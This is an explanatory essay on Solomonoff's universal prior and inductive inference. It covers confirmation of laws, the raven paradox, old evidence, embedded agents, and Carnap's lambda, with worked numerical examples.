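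### Can a history make a pattern unlearnable?

After 110, the three-hypothesis agent has only the fair-coin hypothesis left, so its forecast stays at 0.5 forever, even if every later bit is a 1. After that single 0, the agent can't learn this very simple pattern, because none of its hypotheses predicts one 0 followed by endless 1s.

This cannot happen with M. Dominance holds for every string, including a history x followed by a continuation y, so M(xy) is at least w(h) × h(xy). Dividing both sides by M(x) gives

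M(y | x) ≥ w(h | x) × h(y | x).

The posterior therefore dominates every hypothesis that the history has not refuted, with the current weight in place of the original one.

For patterns that start only after the history, we need a hypothesis that changes its rule partway. Let r be any hypothesis about the continuation, such as "only 1s from here on". Define h* as the hypothesis that uses M's own probabilities for the first n symbols and then switches to r. An algorithm can approach its values from below, so h* is on Levin's list. Dominance then gives, for every history x of n symbols,

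M(xy) ≥ w(h*) × M(x) × r(y), and therefore M(y | x) ≥ w(h*) × r(y).

The content of the history cancels, leaving only its length n. With the weights 2^-K, the extra log loss of M over r on everything after the history is at most K(r) + K(n) plus a constant. For a history of a million symbols, K(n) is at most about 29 bits plus a constant. So an agent that has seen a million symbols of any kind can still learn whatever computable pattern follows, and its past adds little to the bound on its extra loss.

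### Can observations confirm a universal law?

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He assumed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, which makes the probability that it fails to rise tomorrow 1 in 1,826,215. Under the same prior, the probability of k more successes after n successes is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1), so the probability that the sun rises every day for another 5,000 years is only about 1/2. As k grows without limit, the probability falls to zero for any n. An agent with this prior is therefore nearly certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, but it assigns zero probability to the law "the sun rises every day", however many sunrises it has seen.

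Laplace's prior has the problem of the zero prior. It spreads its weight evenly over all biases, so the bias of exactly 1 that the law requires has weight zero, and no evidence can raise that weight.

The philosopher Patrick Maher tried to avoid the problem by assuming a finite population. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the probabilities are still unacceptably low. If there are a million ravens and an observer has seen a thousand, all black, the probability that all million are black is 1,001 / 1,000,001, or about 0.1%. Scientists commonly accept such laws after examining a far smaller share of the cases.

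One could settle for a weaker law, such as "at least 99.9% of ravens are black", which has a probability of 99.3% under Laplace's prior after 5,000 black ravens. Hutter considers this not unreasonable, but Rathmanner and Hutter object that it would make the sentence "all ravens are black" either meaningless or certainly false.

They prefer to reserve some weight for the strict law. If half the weight goes to "all black" and half to Laplace's prior, belief in the law after n black ravens is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is about 99% after a hundred. "No ravens are black" and "exactly half are black" seem equally reasonable candidates for reserved weight, and Rathmanner and Hutter see no reason to exclude a fraction such as 1/π. The universal prior gives positive weight to all of these, since it covers every computable bias and every computable stream. Because M(111…1) never falls below the weight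 of "all ones", the probability that the 1s continue forever tends to 1 as more of them arrive.

Hutter is right that the universal prior avoids giving such laws zero probability, but this is entirely because it reserves weight for them. The three-hypothesis example also reserves weight for "all ones", and belief in that law rises from 1/4 to 8/9 after four observations. M reserves weight for a much broader range of hypotheses, but each incomputable stream still has weight zero. Sterkenburg regards the restriction to computable sources as an inductive assumption like any other, though a very general one.

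Rathmanner and Hutter leave open whether M provides the right degree of confirmation. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, show that belief in a true law such as "all ravens are black" approaches certainty more slowly than any computable rate, because some short programs print a counterexample only after an enormous delay. "Black ravens up to number 10^(10^10), then a white one" is a short description, and no one will ever observe enough ravens to refute it. An agent can therefore be very confident about the next thousand ravens while some of its doubt about the law persists almost indefinitely.

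### When a black raven counts against the law

Nicod's criterion, named after the French philosopher Jean Nicod, is the intuitive principle that observing an F that is a G raises belief that all Fs are Gs. For example, each black raven should raise belief that all ravens are black. The criterion leads to a paradox associated with the philosopher Carl Hempel when combined with the plausible assumption that logically equivalent statements have the same evidence. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple supports the second statement by the criterion, so it must also support the first.

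Many Bayesians accept this conclusion and add that the apple's support is tiny. Leike and Hutter reject the criterion instead. They use an example from the statistician I. J. Good, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also retells. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Somebody draws a bird at random, and it is a black raven. That draw is about ten times as likely in the second world, so if each world had a probability of 1/2 beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black falls to about 9%.

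The law that all ravens are black can lose support because it is the set of all hypotheses about the observation stream that never produce a non-black raven. These hypotheses can differ in how often they produce black ravens. Belief in the law is their total weight, which can fall when an observation refutes one of the heavier ones.

Leike and Hutter build a universal prior in which seeing a black raven at the first step lowers belief in the law that all ravens are black. Each observation is a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven. They put weight 1/2 on an endless stream of non-black non-ravens, 1/4 on endless black ravens, and slightly less than 1/4 on one black raven followed by endless non-black ravens. The small remainder goes to an ordinary universal prior, which makes the whole mixture universal. Belief in the law starts at 75% or a little more.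 A black raven rules out the first hypothesis, and belief in the law drops to about 50%.

They sort the programs that fit the history so far into five groups to find out how often such drops occur. The last column gives the weights in the example, ignoring the small remainder.

| Group | Ever prints a non-black raven? | What it does at this step | Weight in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Prints a different symbol | 1/2 |
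| B | Yes | Prints a different symbol | 0 |
| C | No | Prints the observed symbol | 1/4 |
| D | Yes, later | Prints the observed symbol | 1/4 |
| E | No | Prints nothing more | 0 |

Before the observation, the odds on the law are A + C + E to B + D. Afterwards only C and D remain, so the odds are C to D. The observation raises the odds if B × C is greater than (A + E) × D, and lowers them if it is smaller. In the example, B × C is 0 and (A + E) × D is 1/8, so the odds fall.

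Suppose the stream is computable and obeys the law. A program that departs from the stream at step t must in effect contain the number t, so A and B are both about 2^-K(t), up to constant factors. C stays above a fixed positive value, while D shrinks to zero. The normalised prior gives the stream no probability of ending, so E is zero and we only compare B × C with A × D. Because A and B are of similar size and D shrinks, A × D eventually stays below B × C. Belief in the law can therefore fall at only finitely many steps, and it rises at every step after those.

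Without normalisation, belief in the law falls infinitely often because of group E, even if every observation is a black raven. Leike and Hutter describe a program that starts from a simple number n and copies the stream. Before each new symbol, it searches for a short description of its current position. At the first position that has none, the search never ends and the program prints nothing more. The program contains only n, so it is much shorter than any program that prints a wrong symbol at that position. When the next black raven arrives, the law loses more support from programs that stopped than its rivals lose from programs that printed something else.

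This last result depends on Leike and Hutter's convention that a stream that ends obeys the law, because it contains no non-black raven. If we count such streams against the law instead, the condition for a rise becomes (B + E) × C > A × D, which holds from some step on for the same reason as under the normalised prior. So the infinitely many drops have more to do with how we treat the semimeasure's missing probability than with ravens.

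The finite result covers only single computable streams. Leike and Hutter show that for some incomputable streams, the normalised belief also falls infinitely often. Their bounds don't settle whether this happens when nature draws the three permitted kinds of object at random with equal chances, and the answer may depend on the reference machine and the particular draws. They also prove that if the agent keeps seeing objects other than black ravens on a computable stream that obeys the law, there is a step at which a black raven would have lowered its belief, with or without normalisation. A black raven that breaks a long pattern rules out the simple explanation, and a fixed share of the remaining programs will go on to print a non-black raven.

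These drops are not a fault in the universal prior. Leike and Hutter require Nicod's criterion to hold after every possible history, and a history can contain any background knowledge, including the facts of Good's example. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) argues that one can refute any rule of induction of this kind if background knowledge is unrestricted.

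### Can old evidence support a new theory?

Astronomers knew long before Einstein found general relativity that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explains the extra shift. For a Bayesian, however, evidence that an agent has already observed seems unable to support a later theory, because the agent already gives that evidence probability 1 and conditioning on it again changes nothing. It is also unclear what prior the new theory should have, since its author may have designed it to fit the evidence.

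Hutter claims that the universal prior formally solves the problem. It includes every computable hypothesis from the start, even those nobody has thought of, and gives each a weight of 2^-K(h) that doesn't depend on what anyone has observed. Designing a theory to fit the data brings no advantage if the fit makes the theory longer. Suppose the evidence is a thousand patternless bits. A hypothesis that simply lists them has a prior weight of about 2^-1000. The fair-coin hypothesis has a much larger prior weight but gives these bits a probability of 2^-1000. After the update, the two hypotheses have roughly equal weight.

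A real reasoner has only a partial list of hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend giving a late hypothesis the weight it would have had at the beginning and then updating it on the whole history. Suppose the three-hypothesis agent has seen 110110110, which leaves only the coin, and then someone thinks of "110 repeated". If the new hypothesis gets a prior weight of 1/100, its prior times its likelihood is also 1/100, because it predicts every bit with certainty. For the coin, the product is about 1/2 × 1/512, or roughly 1/1,000. The nine bits the agent had already seen therefore raise the new hypothesis from 1% to about 91% of the weight. This is a sensible account of how old evidence can support a new theory.

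However, this recipe isn't conditioning, because the agent changes its prior after seeing the data. Strictly, Hutter's solution applies only to an ideal agent that never has a new idea, but the original question was about scientists, who do have new ideas. Scientists also can't compute the weight 2^-K(h), so they have to search for short descriptions of the theory when they have already seen the evidence.

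The choice of reference machine causes a further difficulty. Sterkenburg notes that two machines can disagree by any amount about the complexity of a given string, so someone who chose the machine after seeing the evidence could give a fitted theory a short description. Hutter's penalty for fitting works only if the machine was chosen before the evidence was seen. A scientist who already knows about Mercury would have to ask which machine they would have chosen without that knowledge, which is close to the counterfactual question the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

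## What does the posterior say about the world behind the observations?

The universal prior assigns probabilities to strings of observations, but most human beliefs are about the world behind those observations, such as an astronomer's belief that Mercury has an iron core. To find such a belief in the posterior, we have to look inside the programs that make up M.

Some programs print a stream by first computing a world. One part of such a program, the law, generates the state of the world at each moment, and here includes the world's starting conditions. The other part, the locating rule, picks out one observer in that world and outputs whatever reaches that observer's senses. If the law takes L bits and the locating rule takes l bits, the program has a prior weight of about 2^-(L+l). An agent's degree of belief that Mercury has an iron core is then the share of posterior weight on programs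 whose world contains a Mercury with an iron core.

This definition is loose because someone has to decide which of a program's internal states count as Mercury, and many programs print the same stream without computing anything that resembles a planet.

### What does it cost to find the observer?

For example, a world might consist of an endless row of lamps. At time t, lamp k is on if k divides t exactly and off otherwise. The observer sees only one lamp, which produces the stream 001001001… if it is lamp 3. The prior in this example gives this law a weight of 1/2 and a fair coin the other 1/2. The prior divides the law's weight among the lamps, with half for lamp 1, a quarter for lamp 2, an eighth for lamp 3 and so on, so locating lamp k takes k bits.

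| History | Law: weight × likelihood | Coin: weight × likelihood | Belief in the law | Lamps still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | all |
| 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3 and above |
| 001 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 001001 | 1/16 | 1/128 | 8/9 | 3 |

The agent learns from the first three bits, 001, which lamp it is watching, but its belief in the law doesn't change. The law needs a three-bit locating rule to produce 001, which carries a factor of 1/8, and a fair coin also produces 001 with probability 1/8. From the fourth bit on, each bit the law predicts correctly doubles its odds against the coin.

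The same arithmetic applies to richer worlds. Suppose the law takes 1,000 bits and the locating rule 400. If we ignore the coin program's short length, the world program has more posterior weight than the coin program once the history is longer than 1,400 bits, and about a million times more at 1,420 bits. A single picture from the robot's camera contains far more bits than that.

A stronger rival than the coin is a program that prints "001" over and over. It also predicts everything the observer at lamp 3 will see, and it may well be shorter than the law and the locating rule together. In that case, most of the posterior weight goes to a program with no lamps in it. Computing a world shortens the program when many separate regularities in the stream have a common source. A robot that sees a bell swing, hears it ring and later finds it in the same place needs three rules to describe its stream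 directly, but one bell may account for all three regularities.

Hutter applies this accounting to physics. He argues that a theory of everything is incomplete unless it also locates the observer, and that we should compare theories by the combined length of the law and the locating rule. If we counted only the law, a trivial theory would rank first. The string formed by writing the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another contains every finite history, and the law that generates it is only a few bits long. But locating a typical history of n bits in this string takes about n bits, which is no better than writing the history down. If the history has a pattern, the locating rule can be shorter, but only because it contains the pattern itself, so the law still doesn't shorten the description.

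### Does random experience count against the universal prior?

*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior*, an online post, raises an objection from quantum physics. Suppose an observer tosses a quantum coin a million times and sees no pattern. According to the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurements, every sequence of outcomes for the next thousand tosses is equally likely. But M seems to favor simple continuations, such as a thousand heads. Any program that fits the history must already encode a million patternless bits, and a simple continuation should add the least to the program's length. The post adds that anyone can get quantum coin tosses from the internet, and so can easily observe a string whose probability under M is extremely close to zero.

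The tiny probability is harmless, because even the Born rule gives any particular sequence of a million tosses a probability of 2^-1,000,000. M's probability should be compared with this number. The fair coin is one of the hypotheses in M, so if its weight is 2^-10, M gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^-1,000,010.

The claim about the next thousand tosses is partly right. The hypothesis "a fair coin for the first million tosses, then heads forever" gives the history exactly the same probability as the plain fair coin, so the million tosses don't count against it. A change of rule after n symbols takes only about K(n) extra bits to describe, and K(n) is small when n is a million. M therefore gives a thousand heads in a row a probability that is small but far greater than 2^-1000. This seems reasonable, because a physicist who saw a thousand heads would also suspect the equipment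 before accepting such a coincidence.

The post goes further and claims that the first hundred simple programs that fit the history outweigh everything else in the mixture, however long the history is. This would contradict Solomonoff's convergence theorem, by which M's forecasts on a fair coin approach 1/2 with probability 1. The argument leaves out programs that copy random input, which represent the coin hypothesis. They need one more input bit for each bit observed and no end marker, whereas a deterministic program must contain the million bits and also mark where they end.

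The post accepts that the mixture includes the Born rule and that M's probabilities can therefore be lower than the coin's by at most a constant factor. It argues that experiments should have detected this factor, but the factor applies only once to the whole stream. With a weight of 2^-10 on the coin, the tosses can favour the Born rule over M by at most 1,024 to 1, whether there are a million of them or a billion. An observer who updated towards the Born rule on this evidence would have started with a mixture of M and the fair coin, and that mixture is itself a universal prior.

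In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world is deterministic and every outcome of each toss happens in some branch. The law may be short, but the locating rule needs the same bits, one per toss, to pick out the observer's branch, so describing n tosses takes L + n bits. A law that uses a fair coin at each toss takes about as many bits, and the tosses give the agent no way to decide between the two accounts.

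### Are expectations of observations enough?

An agent can compute its forecasts without interpreting a program's internal states. In the comments on Wei Dai's post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), where the dispute over learning speed arose, people also discussed whether such an agent lacks anything. The post called the universal prior wrong or incomplete, partly because of halting oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions no program can answer.

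The posterior may contain beliefs about the world, because some of the programs in the mixture compute a universe. Participants disagreed about this. One held that everything an agent with Solomonoff's prior believes is an expectation of sense data, "and nothing more". Another replied that a prior gives credences to possible states of the world, which then generate the observations. A separate comment claimed that a universal prior must list all the ways a universe could be, but its author later withdrew this because the prior is over algorithms that generate sensory input. That correction is accurate, since a program doesn't have to compute a universe to be in the mixture.

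Yudkowsky defended the focus on prediction. In an earlier reply to Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), he wrote that using Solomonoff's distribution doesn't require assuming that the universe is computable. He said the distribution is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe, including those used by people who believe it is incomputable. In the 2010 thread, he suggested thinking of the distribution as a mixture of all computable ways of predicting the universe rather than all computable models of it.

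The two positions differ on things the agent will never observe. Suppose the observer at lamp 3 considers a second world in which the row of lamps ends at number 1,000. Both worlds give this observer the same stream forever. If specifying the end of the row takes 15 extra bits, the odds start at about 33,000 to 1 in favour of the endless row, and no observation will ever change them. These odds come entirely from the choice of reference machine, and another machine could reverse them. So the agent has beliefs about parts of the world it will never observe, but experience can't correct them.

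These beliefs don't affect forecasts of the stream, but they matter to an agent that cares whether lamp 2,000 is on. Dai made a related point that Yudkowsky found potentially convincing. If an agent's goals are about the world, describing the world in a richer logical language might improve its decisions without improving its predictions of sensory experience. Another participant suspected that the human concept of expectation is broader than anything M can capture, because M's expectations are only about observations. Expectations about observations are therefore enough for a pure forecaster, but not for anyone with goals beyond their own experience, such as a person making a will.

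### Can a shared world come from separate observers?

In *From observers to physics via algorithmic information theory*, the physicist Markus Müller takes the states of single observers as basic and derives an external world from them. His first example is a guinea pig called Abby, who passes from one state to the next with probabilities based on algorithmic information theory. He argues that, with high probability, her experience will be well described by a simple computational process, which she may call her external world. A function recovers her history from the state of the process, so it serves as a locating rule.

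A second simple function might read out another history from the same process, such as the information in the brain of Bambi, an animal Abby can see. Abby can then predict what Bambi will experience, for instance that Bambi will see the sun rise tomorrow. But in Müller's theory, Bambi's experience depends on Bambi's own states, and nothing guarantees in advance that the probabilities based on those states match Abby's. If they didn't, the Bambi that Abby sees would be a kind of zombie, behaving like an observer while the real Bambi experienced something else.

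Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities agree closely once Bambi is old enough. The process and the function that reads out Bambi's history together form one more hypothesis about her stream, with a weight of about 2^-(L+l), where l is now the number of bits needed to locate Bambi. Universal forecasts converge to those of any such hypothesis on histories typical of that hypothesis. They converge sooner when the shared process and the function for Bambi are simpler.

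This gives Müller a reply to the charge that a theory of single observers can't explain why people agree about what they see. But the agreement is only probabilistic, and a very young Bambi might still diverge from Abby's predictions. The theorem also doesn't show that observers come before the world. Someone who starts with a law and adds a locating rule for each observer can use the same programs and weights, and will get the same forecasts.

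### An agent outside the world it models

The agent that uses M gives no weight to any world in which it exists as it really is. Every world it considers is computed by a program on the list, and no program can compute M's forecasts exactly. A world program can contain an observer whose senses it reads out, but that observer can at best approximate those forecasts.

Hutter's AIXI separates the agent from its world in a second way. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to each action, but it takes those actions as inputs and doesn't predict them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such agents decoupled. A decoupled agent's hypotheses can include other agents but never the agent itself. The paper proposes "embedded" agents, whose hypotheses describe a universe that includes the agent. An embedded agent predicts a single sequence containing both its observations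 and its actions, and it updates on both.

Suppose an agent and its exact copy must each simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The agent assigns equal probability to two universes, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. An embedded agent that finds itself cooperating rules out the second universe and becomes certain that its copy cooperates too. A decoupled agent doesn't treat its own action as evidence about its environment, so it still gives the copy's cooperation a probability of 1/2.

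A universal prior favours universes that contain copies of the agent over universes that contain unrelated agents. Describing the agent might take 500 bits, and describing an unrelated second agent another 500. If the second agent is a copy, the program that generates the universe can reuse the first description for perhaps 20 extra bits, which makes this universe 2^480 times more probable before any observation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes a proof that a universal prior over universes always creates some statistical dependence between the agent's behaviour and its environment.

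Whether an agent should act on this dependence is controversial. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player is a copy of the agent. An agent following evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about what the copy will do, so it cooperates. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its choice causes, and therefore defects. An agent can predict its own actions under either theory, although the embedded agents in the paper use evidential reasoning.

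The true universe must still be among the agent's hypotheses, which is hard to arrange when that universe contains the agent itself. The paper uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. With these, the agent can give weight to universes that contain agents like itself. This answers the first form of the objection, but it requires going beyond Levin's list to machines that nobody could build. The agent also still receives its observations through a fixed channel, which leaves open what it can be certain of when something arrives there.

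### What exactly does the agent become certain of?

Conditioning gives probability 1 to whatever the agent has learned, which for M is the exact sequence of bits in its history. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, asks what a perceiver could be this certain of. Someone who sees rain through a window can't rule out that the rain is staged on a film set or that the window is a very good screen, so "it is raining" shouldn't get probability 1. Empiricist philosophers traditionally answered that people are certain only of sense data, meaning how things appear to them, but people can be mistaken about appearances too.

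The philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to do without certainty. A glimpse of a tablecloth in a dim room might leave someone with a probability of 0.6 that it is green and 0.4 that it is blue. The probability of any other claim A then follows:

P_new(A) = 0.6 × P_old(A | green) + 0.4 × P_old(A | blue).

Carnap pointed out in letters to Jeffrey in 1957 that this rule doesn't explain where the 0.6 comes from. In Schwarz's example, a first glimpse has raised the probability of green from 0.3 to 0.6. A second glimpse from the same spot should change almost nothing, while an equally unclear glimpse from a different angle should count for more. The person's probabilities for tablecloths and other ordinary things may not reflect which glimpse came before, in which case they can't determine how much the new one should count.

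Schwarz's solution is to give each sensory signal a tag and define the prior over pairs of a world and a tag. Suppose a robot is looking at a cloth and gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each. It expects a certain tag with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When the tag arrives, the robot conditions on it, and green rises to 1/2 while red and blue fall to 1/4 each. The robot now expects the same tag if it looks again from the same place, whatever the colour, so a second look barely changes these probabilities.

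The tags can be bare labels. The robot doesn't need to know the electrochemistry of its sensors, and if its designers replace the sensors, they only have to change which signal goes with which tag. The bits of an observation stream can work the same way, so an agent can condition on its history without claiming infallible knowledge of how things look to it. But the agent is certain of its record even where the record is wrong. If a fault flips a stored bit, the agent can only treat the flipped bit as something it observed.

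Schwarz therefore supports updating on the stream, but he doesn't think the agent's beliefs are about the stream. He prefers not to call the probabilities of tags beliefs, because they serve to encode how the agent would revise its beliefs about the world. Applied to M, this would mean that the forecasts of bits only encode how the agent would revise its beliefs, and that the beliefs themselves are in the programs that compute worlds. This fits how people talk about their beliefs better than the view that they only expect sense data. It also makes the problem of the unseen lamps more serious, since some of those beliefs depend on the reference machine forever.

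A robot can be certain about its tags and still form unreasonable beliefs from them. Schwarz describes a robot whose prior strongly associates a tag with red cloth if the tag arrives now, and with blue cloth if it arrives a moment later. If the tag arrives both times, the robot may become confident that the cloth is red and then, after an identical second look, that it is blue. Both updates follow Bayes' rule, so the fault lies in the prior.

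## Why can two agents make the same forecast and yet learn at different speeds?

An agent that learns by conditioning cannot choose how far to change its forecasts when an observation arrives. Even so, some agents change their forecasts much faster than others. In 2010, two people argued in the comments under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* about whether a designer could set this speed.

One commenter argued that an agent's starting probabilities hardly matter because observations soon outweigh them. Someone could build an agent that was very confident in its priors and updated slowly, but the commenter thought few people would want one that adapts so badly. When a critic asked what update speed could mean for a Bayesian, the commenter gave the example of an agent that assigns heads a probability of 0.5 and then sees ten heads in a row. If the agent had already watched a thousand tosses of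 this coin, it should barely change its forecast. If it had heard that the coin was a magician's and biased, its 0.5 might only mean that it didn't know which way the bias went, and it should change its forecast a lot.

The critic replied that these agents differ in their priors. Each performs exactly one Bayesian update per toss, and Bayes' rule has no speed setting. The commenter then wrote out two series of forecasts, one rising from 0.5 to 0.500004 and the other from 0.5 to 0.96 in the same number of steps, and thought "update speed" a good name for the difference. "That's a statistic, not a parameter", the critic answered, meaning that we can calculate the speed from an agent's forecasts but it isn't an input to the updating rule. The critic added that the prior ultimately determines it. Someone else in the discussion made the same point in reply to Dai, writing that how a Bayesian agent's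 beliefs change is "fixed by the prior itself".

The commenter's last analogy was the Game of Life, in which patterns travel across a grid of cells at different speeds even though the rule that updates the cells never changes. The critic agreed but added that the initial configuration determines those speeds, which the commenter said they had never denied. By the end, the critic thought there might be no disagreement and apologised for not having looked for a sympathetic reading. The critic would not have objected to the phrase "priors that result in slow updating". However, they still disagreed about whether an agent's certainty is separate from its beliefs about the world, and about how much the prior matters for eventually reaching accurate beliefs.

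### One coin, four priors

The table gives numbers for the commenter's example. Under the first three priors, the coin has a fixed bias (its probability of landing heads) that the agent doesn't know. Under the fourth, a version of the critic's rigged coin, the coin can land heads only ten times.

| Prior | Before any toss | After 1 head | After 2 heads | After 10 heads | After 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
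| Beta(1,1): all biases equally likely | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| Beta(500,500): bias close to 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.545 |
| Magician's coin: bias 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Fair until the tenth head, then always tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

A Beta(a,b) prior spreads its weight over the possible biases θ in proportion to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). If a and b are both 1, this expression is constant, and the forecasts follow Laplace's rule. If both are 500, about 95% of the weight lies between 0.47 and 0.53. A history with s heads and f tails has the likelihood θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Multiplying the prior by this gives another Beta distribution, Beta(a+s, b+f), and the forecast is its mean:

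P(heads next) = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

After ten heads, this is 11/12 for Beta(1,1) and 510/1,010 for Beta(500,500).

With the magician's coin, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the bias 0.9 by nine, so ten heads make them about 3.5 billion to one. The forecast levels off at 0.9 because the agent has no hypothesis with a higher bias. It is higher than the Beta(1,1) agent's forecast for the first seven heads and lower from the eighth, so which agent learns faster depends on how many heads they have seen.

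The rigged coin shows that a forecast can also move away from what the agent has just seen. Under this prior, the probability of another head falls all at once, to zero, after the tenth head, so there is no forecast after a hundred heads. The fall is more gradual with a pack of ten red and ten black cards. As red cards come out, the probability that the next card is red goes from 10/20 to 9/19 to 8/18.

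All four agents give probability 1/2 to the string 1, meaning heads on the first toss. They disagree about the string 11, giving it 0.333, 0.25025, 0.41 and 0.25, in the order of the table. Dividing each number by 1/2 gives that agent's forecast for heads on the second toss after heads on the first. So the agents had different stream priors from the start, which their forecasts for the first toss alone could not reveal.

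A forecast that moves fast can still end up wrong. Suppose the coin's true bias is 0.6 and 10,000 tosses produce 6,000 heads. The Beta(500,500) agent now forecasts heads with probability 0.591, while the magician agent is practically certain that the bias is 0.9 and will remain so. All these agents share an updating scheme, so this counts against the commenter's claim that convergence on accurate beliefs is a property of the updating scheme and has little to do with the prior. The commenter did make an exception for priors that contain zeros, but seems to have meant zeros on finite sequences of observations. The magician agent gives every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability, but it gives some biases a probability of zero.

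### Real and imaginary observations

Zabell (1991) lists the urn named after the mathematician George Pólya among the basic elements of the classical theory of such forecasts, alongside the rule of succession. The urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* white ones. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the first ten draws are all red, it then holds 11 red balls out of 12. If it starts with 500 of each, it holds 510 out of 1,010. These fractions are the two Beta forecasts. The two urns follow the same procedure and differ only in what they held at the start.

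Statisticians call the starting balls pseudo-counts because they affect the forecasts just as observations do. They may also stand for real observations. If an agent with the Beta(1,1) prior sees 499 heads and 499 tails, its posterior is Beta(500,500), and from then on it responds to every toss exactly as the slow agent does. The fast and slow learners can therefore be the same agent at different times. When the urn holds N balls and the forecast is p, one more head raises the forecast by (1 − p) / (N + 1). This step shrinks as the urn fills, so an agent with a Beta prior slows down as it learns.

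A single agent can also learn about different coins at different speeds. Its stream prior covers everything it observes, including where its coins come from. After years of watching people handle money, it may give a coin from a bank something like the Beta(500,500) prior and a coin from a magician's pocket a much wider one. It derives both by conditioning the same stream prior on the same history. Ten heads from the magician's coin will then change its forecasts for that coin much more than ten heads from the bank's coin will change its forecasts for the bank's.

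### What does Carnap's lambda set?

Carnap gave the number of pseudo-counts a symbol of its own. Let n be the number of observations so far, nᵢ the number of times outcome i occurred, and gᵢ the probability of that outcome before any observation. His rule is

P(i next) = (nᵢ + λgᵢ) / (n + λ).

Huttegger (2016) explains that Carnap's 1950 system was much more restricted, treating all outcomes as equally probable beforehand, and that Carnap added λ in *A Continuum of Inductive Methods*. For a coin with g = 1/2, setting λ = 2 gives (nᵢ + 1) / (n + 2), which is Laplace's rule and the Beta(1,1) case. Setting λ = 1000 gives (nᵢ + 500) / (n + 1000), the Beta(500,500) case.

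As Li, in *How to confirm “all ravens are black”?*, shows, the rule is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the initial probability:

n/(n + λ) × nᵢ/n + λ/(n + λ) × gᵢ.

The two weights are equal when n = λ. After ten heads in ten tosses, an agent with λ = 2 gives the observed frequency of heads a weight of about 83%, while an agent with λ = 1000 gives it about 1%. Li calls λ an "index of caution".

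At λ = ∞, the initial probability has all the weight and the agent never learns. For a coin with g = 1/2, this is the uniform prior over toss sequences. At λ = 0, the forecast is the observed frequency, so after one head the agent is certain that the next toss will be heads. The corresponding prior puts weight 1/2 on "always heads" and 1/2 on "always tails". After a head and then a tail, Carnap's formula still gives 1/2 for the next toss, but the prior gave that history probability zero, so conditioning gives no forecast.

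Carnap preferred to set λ equal to the number of kinds of outcome, which makes learning depend on the agent's vocabulary. After ten draws from an urn, all red, an agent that distinguishes only red from not red gives another red ball a probability of 11/12, while an agent that distinguishes ten colours gives it 11/20. In *Why Inductive Logic Needs Solomonoff Prior?* (2014), Li asks which language is correct.

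It would be easy to take λ for the speed setting the critic said did not exist, since turning it up makes an agent slower. But it's a setting of the prior. For a coin, choosing λ and g means choosing the distribution Beta(λg, λ(1−g)), and ordinary conditioning does the rest. If λ were part of the updating rule, the agent could turn it at any time. Consider what would happen if an agent with λ = 2 switched to λ = 1000 after ten heads. Its forecast would drop from 0.917 to 0.505 without any new observation, which is not something conditioning can do. (Some modified versions of Bayes' rule do include a learning rate.)

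λ is a parameter for someone choosing a prior from Carnap's family, but a statistic for someone studying an agent that already has one, because two of the agent's forecasts are enough to calculate it. If the first toss is heads, λ equals the agent's probability of tails after that toss, divided by how much the toss lowered the probability. For Laplace's rule, this is 1/3 divided by (1/2 − 1/3), or 2.

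The family is also too narrow to include the magician agent. Matching that agent's forecast of 0.82 after one head requires a λ of about 0.56, but that λ gives 0.973 after ten heads, whereas the agent gives 0.9. Romeyn's *Hypotheses and Inductive Predictions* shows that Carnap's continuum results from one particular way of dividing up the hypotheses, and that a different division produces different predictions.

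A theorem of the English philosopher W. E. Johnson singles out Carnap's rules. It assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter and that the forecast for an outcome depends only on how often that outcome has occurred and on the total number of observations. The second assumption is called the "sufficientness postulate". With three or more kinds of outcome, the two assumptions leave only Carnap's rules, whose priors are the Dirichlet distributions, the counterpart of the Beta distributions for more than two outcomes. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes how Carnap later followed the same reasoning independently, in the years leading up to 1952. With only two outcomes, the postulate adds nothing, because the count of heads and the total already determine the count of tails, so the magician's prior can satisfy both assumptions without belonging to Carnap's family.

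### Can a rule learn too slowly to believe a law?

Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the law that a coin always lands heads. Li shows that the same is true for every λ above zero and attributes this to the speed of convergence. The probability of an endless run of heads is the product of the forecasts for each toss. For a coin with g = 1/2, the forecast after n heads falls short of 1 by (λ/2) / (n + λ). These shortfalls shrink only about as fast as 1/n, so their sum is infinite and the product is zero. At λ = 0, the agent instead becomes certain of the law after a single head.

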